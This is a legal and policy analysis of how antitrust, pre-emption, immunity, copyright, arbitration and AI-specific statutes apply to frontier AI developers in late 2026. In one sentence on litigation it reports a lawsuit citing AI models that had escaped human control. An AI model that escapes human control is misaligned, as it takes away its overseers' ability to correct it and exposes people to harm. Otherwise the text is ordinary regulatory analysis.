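| Each decides separately to delay a model | None |
| Jointly ask Congress to impose a delay | Very low, because the law protects petitions to government |
| Share details of a dangerous flaw | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Adopt a common safety test | Moderate, higher if the test shuts out smaller rivals |
| Agree that nobody will release a stronger model for six months | High |

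The last row matters most to anyone who wants a pause. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. His request is some evidence that the law was holding the companies back, but not strong evidence, because a company that would rather not slow down can also blame the law. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

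Congress could remove the antitrust risk by passing an exemption. At one stage in 2026, senators had a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for one as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

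History supports the critics of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to ensure that none introduced better controls before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies with an exemption could likewise agree to postpone expensive safeguards, or set a pace that suits whoever is ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose rules for safety talks that would not require it. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

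Developers could also face claims for too little caution. In November, four non-profit groups sought an injunction against five developers under California's unfair competition law, citing models that had escaped human control (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the competition authorities, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. If companies abuse the guidance, it is easier to withdraw than a statute. But such a letter does not bind private claimants, so subscribers could still sue over an agreement the government had approved. A mandatory delay would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same regulation have not made an agreement with each other.

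## How existing law can be displaced or weakened

Changes other than an exemption from competition law could also free AI developers from laws that bind them today. Platforms benefited from such changes when Congress passed Section 230 and when California's voters approved Proposition 22. Whether a law lasts depends partly on who can change it. In the United States, copyright, securities and competition law are mainly federal, so changes to them would come mainly from Congress and the federal courts. Injury, defamation, consumer-protection and charity law are mostly state law, which each state can weaken within its borders and Congress can override nationwide.

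| Route | Who gains | Who can block it | How near it is, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pre-emption of state law | Developers that face state rules or suits | Either house of Congress, or the courts if the president acts alone | Bills but no statute |
| Immunity or a cap on damages | Developers whose models injure people | Legislatures, under pressure from victims and their lawyers | Proposed in Congress and Illinois |
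| Copyright exception for training | Developers without licences | Copyright owners, by lobbying | In force in Japan and, with an opt-out, the EU; stalled in Britain |
| Training abroad | Developers sued over training copies | Courts that treat the model itself as a copy | Available now |
| Arbitration clauses | Developers sued by their own customers | Judges, in some cases | In use |
| Settlements | Defendants who fear a bad precedent | Judges, mainly in class actions | In use |
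| Campaign spending | Companies that want lighter or uniform rules | Voters and rival donors | Well over $100 million raised |

### Federal pre-emption by order and by lawsuit

Federal law displaces state law when Congress writes that into a statute, or when a court finds that the two conflict. Both require a federal law, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, K-12 Dive reported. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans made another attempt that November.

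In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to sue over state AI laws. The order also withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order can't pre-empt state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue and a court must grant an injunction. Commerce was supposed to name the "onerous" laws by March 11, 2026, but had not published a list when the Justice Department joined its first case in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

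That case was xAI's challenge to a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suit may therefore have achieved its purpose. But Colorado's legislators had been arguing over the law since they passed it and had already postponed it once, so the suit alone doesn't explain the change.

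States that went to court have done better so far. Minnesota banned software that turns ordinary photographs into realistic nudes, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department backed it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

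xAI's other appeal could matter more. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge found that xAI was unlikely to win its challenge, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* explains. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fear that a broad ruling for the company could undo other disclosure laws too. Congress could not repair the damage, because the First Amendment limits federal disclosure rules as well.

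In July the FTC also sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, but a company could cite it in court.

### What the bills would displace

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could reach the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the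 draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. As written, it would therefore leave in place the negligence, defamation and consumer-protection claims that developers now face.

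A clause that preserves "generally applicable law" may not protect injury suits from pre-emption. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected an injury suit over a car without an airbag, although the federal car-safety statute said that meeting its standards did not exempt anyone from ordinary injury liability. The Court found that the suit conflicted with the government's plan to phase in different safety devices. In 2008 it held that a jury's verdict on a medical device can count as a state "requirement", which the federal statute on devices displaced. An AI developer could similarly argue that a verdict blaming it for inadequate testing amounts to a state rule on audits. It therefore matters whether a pre-emption bill exempts injury claims by name as well as "generally applicable law".

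A Senate draft reported in September goes further in both removing and adding regulation. It would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

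Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, which would displace weaker state laws but leave those that protect people more than the federal act in force. Sweeping pre-emption is therefore less likely for the next two years. A floor is still uncertain, because Democrats were divided over how to regulate AI even before the election, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

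### One national rule against fifty

The best argument for pre-emption is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A developer can't sensibly train one version for Ohio and another for Oregon, so the strictest large state sets policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also has intelligence about weapons and foreign adversaries that states lack. And states can regulate clumsily. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) objects that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and people who release free models, and wants to limit such duties to frontier AI.

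Opponents reply that the choice is usually between some state rules and none, rather than between one federal rule and fifty state ones, because Congress can agree to remove state law more easily than it can agree on a replacement. The platforms' record supports this argument. An FTC order did not stop Facebook from sharing data about users' friends, while the states obtained product changes from Meta that no federal agency had obtained. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that Congress can learn from the different approaches states are trying.

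So far the opponents have the better case, because the existing frontier laws are few and similar. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day limit. The burden would be much heavier if twenty states demanded different safety tests. Whether pre-emption is worthwhile also depends on what a bill puts in place of the state laws. Giving up three disclosure statutes for a federal power to block a dangerous model might be a good trade if injured people could still sue. LawAI, a legal think tank, similarly opposed passing the June draft as it stood, but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

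### Immunity and caps on damages

A new immunity would weaken injury claims more than most of the pre-emption bills would. Gun makers got immunity in 2005, after cities had sued them over shootings. The statute barred most suits over the criminal use of a gun and required courts to dismiss those already pending. A similar law for AI could end the cases against OpenAI before a jury heard them.

The proposals so far to shield AI developers from liability come with conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish the models' specifications and known limits. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they published safety reports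 and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. That July, Illinois adopted a separate frontier AI bill, about audits.

A law can cap damages and still provide some compensation for victims. Since 1957, American law has limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, but operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. The Illinois bill called for safety reports but no such fund. In Congress, the senators' proposal to class AI systems as products would expand liability instead.

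### Copyright exceptions and training abroad

American developers rely on fair use, a defense that a court can reject after they have copied the works. Several other countries have added exceptions to their copyright laws for data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or images. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, lets companies copy works for analysis, including commercial AI training, if the purpose is not to enjoy the works. It doesn't apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

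The European Union allows commercial data mining of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The opt-out helps a newspaper more than a novelist, who doesn't control most of the sites where copies of her book appear. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics held that the data-mining exception does not cover a model's memorisation of them.

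Britain's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government said it preferred a European-style rule that would allow AI training on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians and authors campaigned against this, the House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons over it, and ministers later dropped the preference. A concentrated group of copyright owners defeated a change that would have helped much larger companies, as Olson's theory would predict.

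A developer could also train a model in Japan and sell it elsewhere, which the London ruling for Stability AI seems to allow in Britain. The EU has tried to prevent this by requiring developers that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which applies wherever the training took place, according to the preamble to its AI Act. Moving the training avoids only one part of copyright law. The developer would still face claims over output, injury or deception, because those depend on where the users are. Moving would also be slow for a company whose chips are already installed in Texas or Tennessee.

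Moving to another state is an easier way for a company to change which corporate law applies to it. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies stop shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, 3% is more than $50 billion of shares.

### Arbitration and settlements

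Companies can weaken a law for their own customers without new legislation. Since 2011 the Supreme Court has let them use arbitration clauses, like the ones Uber's American drivers signed, to rule out class actions. At a Senate hearing in September 2025 a mother testified that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

These clauses bind only people who agreed to them. They can't stop suits by authors, non-users whom a chatbot defames, or state attorneys general, and courts often let minors void their contracts. They can also be expensive for the companies that write them. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate about 5,000 workers' claims one by one, at around $9.5 million in fees before any hearing.

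A settlement can also keep an open legal question from reaching the appeals courts. Megan Garcia's settlement with Character.AI did this with the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Judges must approve class action settlements, and they sometimes refuse. In 2011, a judge rejected Google's settlement with authors partly because it would have licensed Google's future use of whole books, which he thought was a matter for Congress. Anthropic's settlement was much narrower because it released only claims over past conduct.

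### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single national framework for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes broad pre-emption.

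The spending had not led to a pre-emption statute by December 2026. But $125 million is less than Uber and its allies spent on Proposition 22, and a company valued in the hundreds of billions can spend that much every two years. The main effect may be that other legislators see what happened to Bores and decide to sponsor something else, and nobody can count how many do. The split between developers limits the threat, since a legislator attacked by one developer may get help from another.

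### AI-specific laws as a supplement or a replacement

Legislators have begun to write laws for frontier developers in particular. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Main duties | Highest penalty | Who enforces | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
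| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, since August 2026 | Yes, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
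| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal monitoring, outside audit, safety controls, board review | None | Nobody | No |

Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits matter because a false safety report is hard to detect from outside the company, and one feature the stronger platform laws shared was that violations could be detected.

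The American statutes look weak on the other features. A $1 million penalty equals less than 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate it reported in April 2026. Members of the public can't sue for a breach of the safety duties, and no authority has to approve a model. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, with penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated both away before the act took effect. SB 53 also probably changed less than it seems, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before it required them.

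The European rules are much closer to the laws that held up. A fine of 3% of revenue would be about $900 million for Anthropic, and withdrawal from the EU would cost far more. But the Commission acts after a model is on the market, and Europe's record of collecting privacy fines is a reason to wait for the first case before judging the act.

These statutes are more useful as a supplement to older law than as a replacement for it. A jury can measure a developer's care against its published framework, and an incident report can prove what the developer knew. If Congress or a state made compliance a complete defence to injury claims, the same documents would protect the developer instead.

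The White House accord is the weakest of the four. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to form monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

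Older law may already give such a promise a little force. The FTC could treat breaking it as deception, as it did with Facebook, and investors in the listed companies could sue if the promise misled them. A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one would risk both FTC action and investor suits, but one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings would be much safer, unless it had also promised to act on them.
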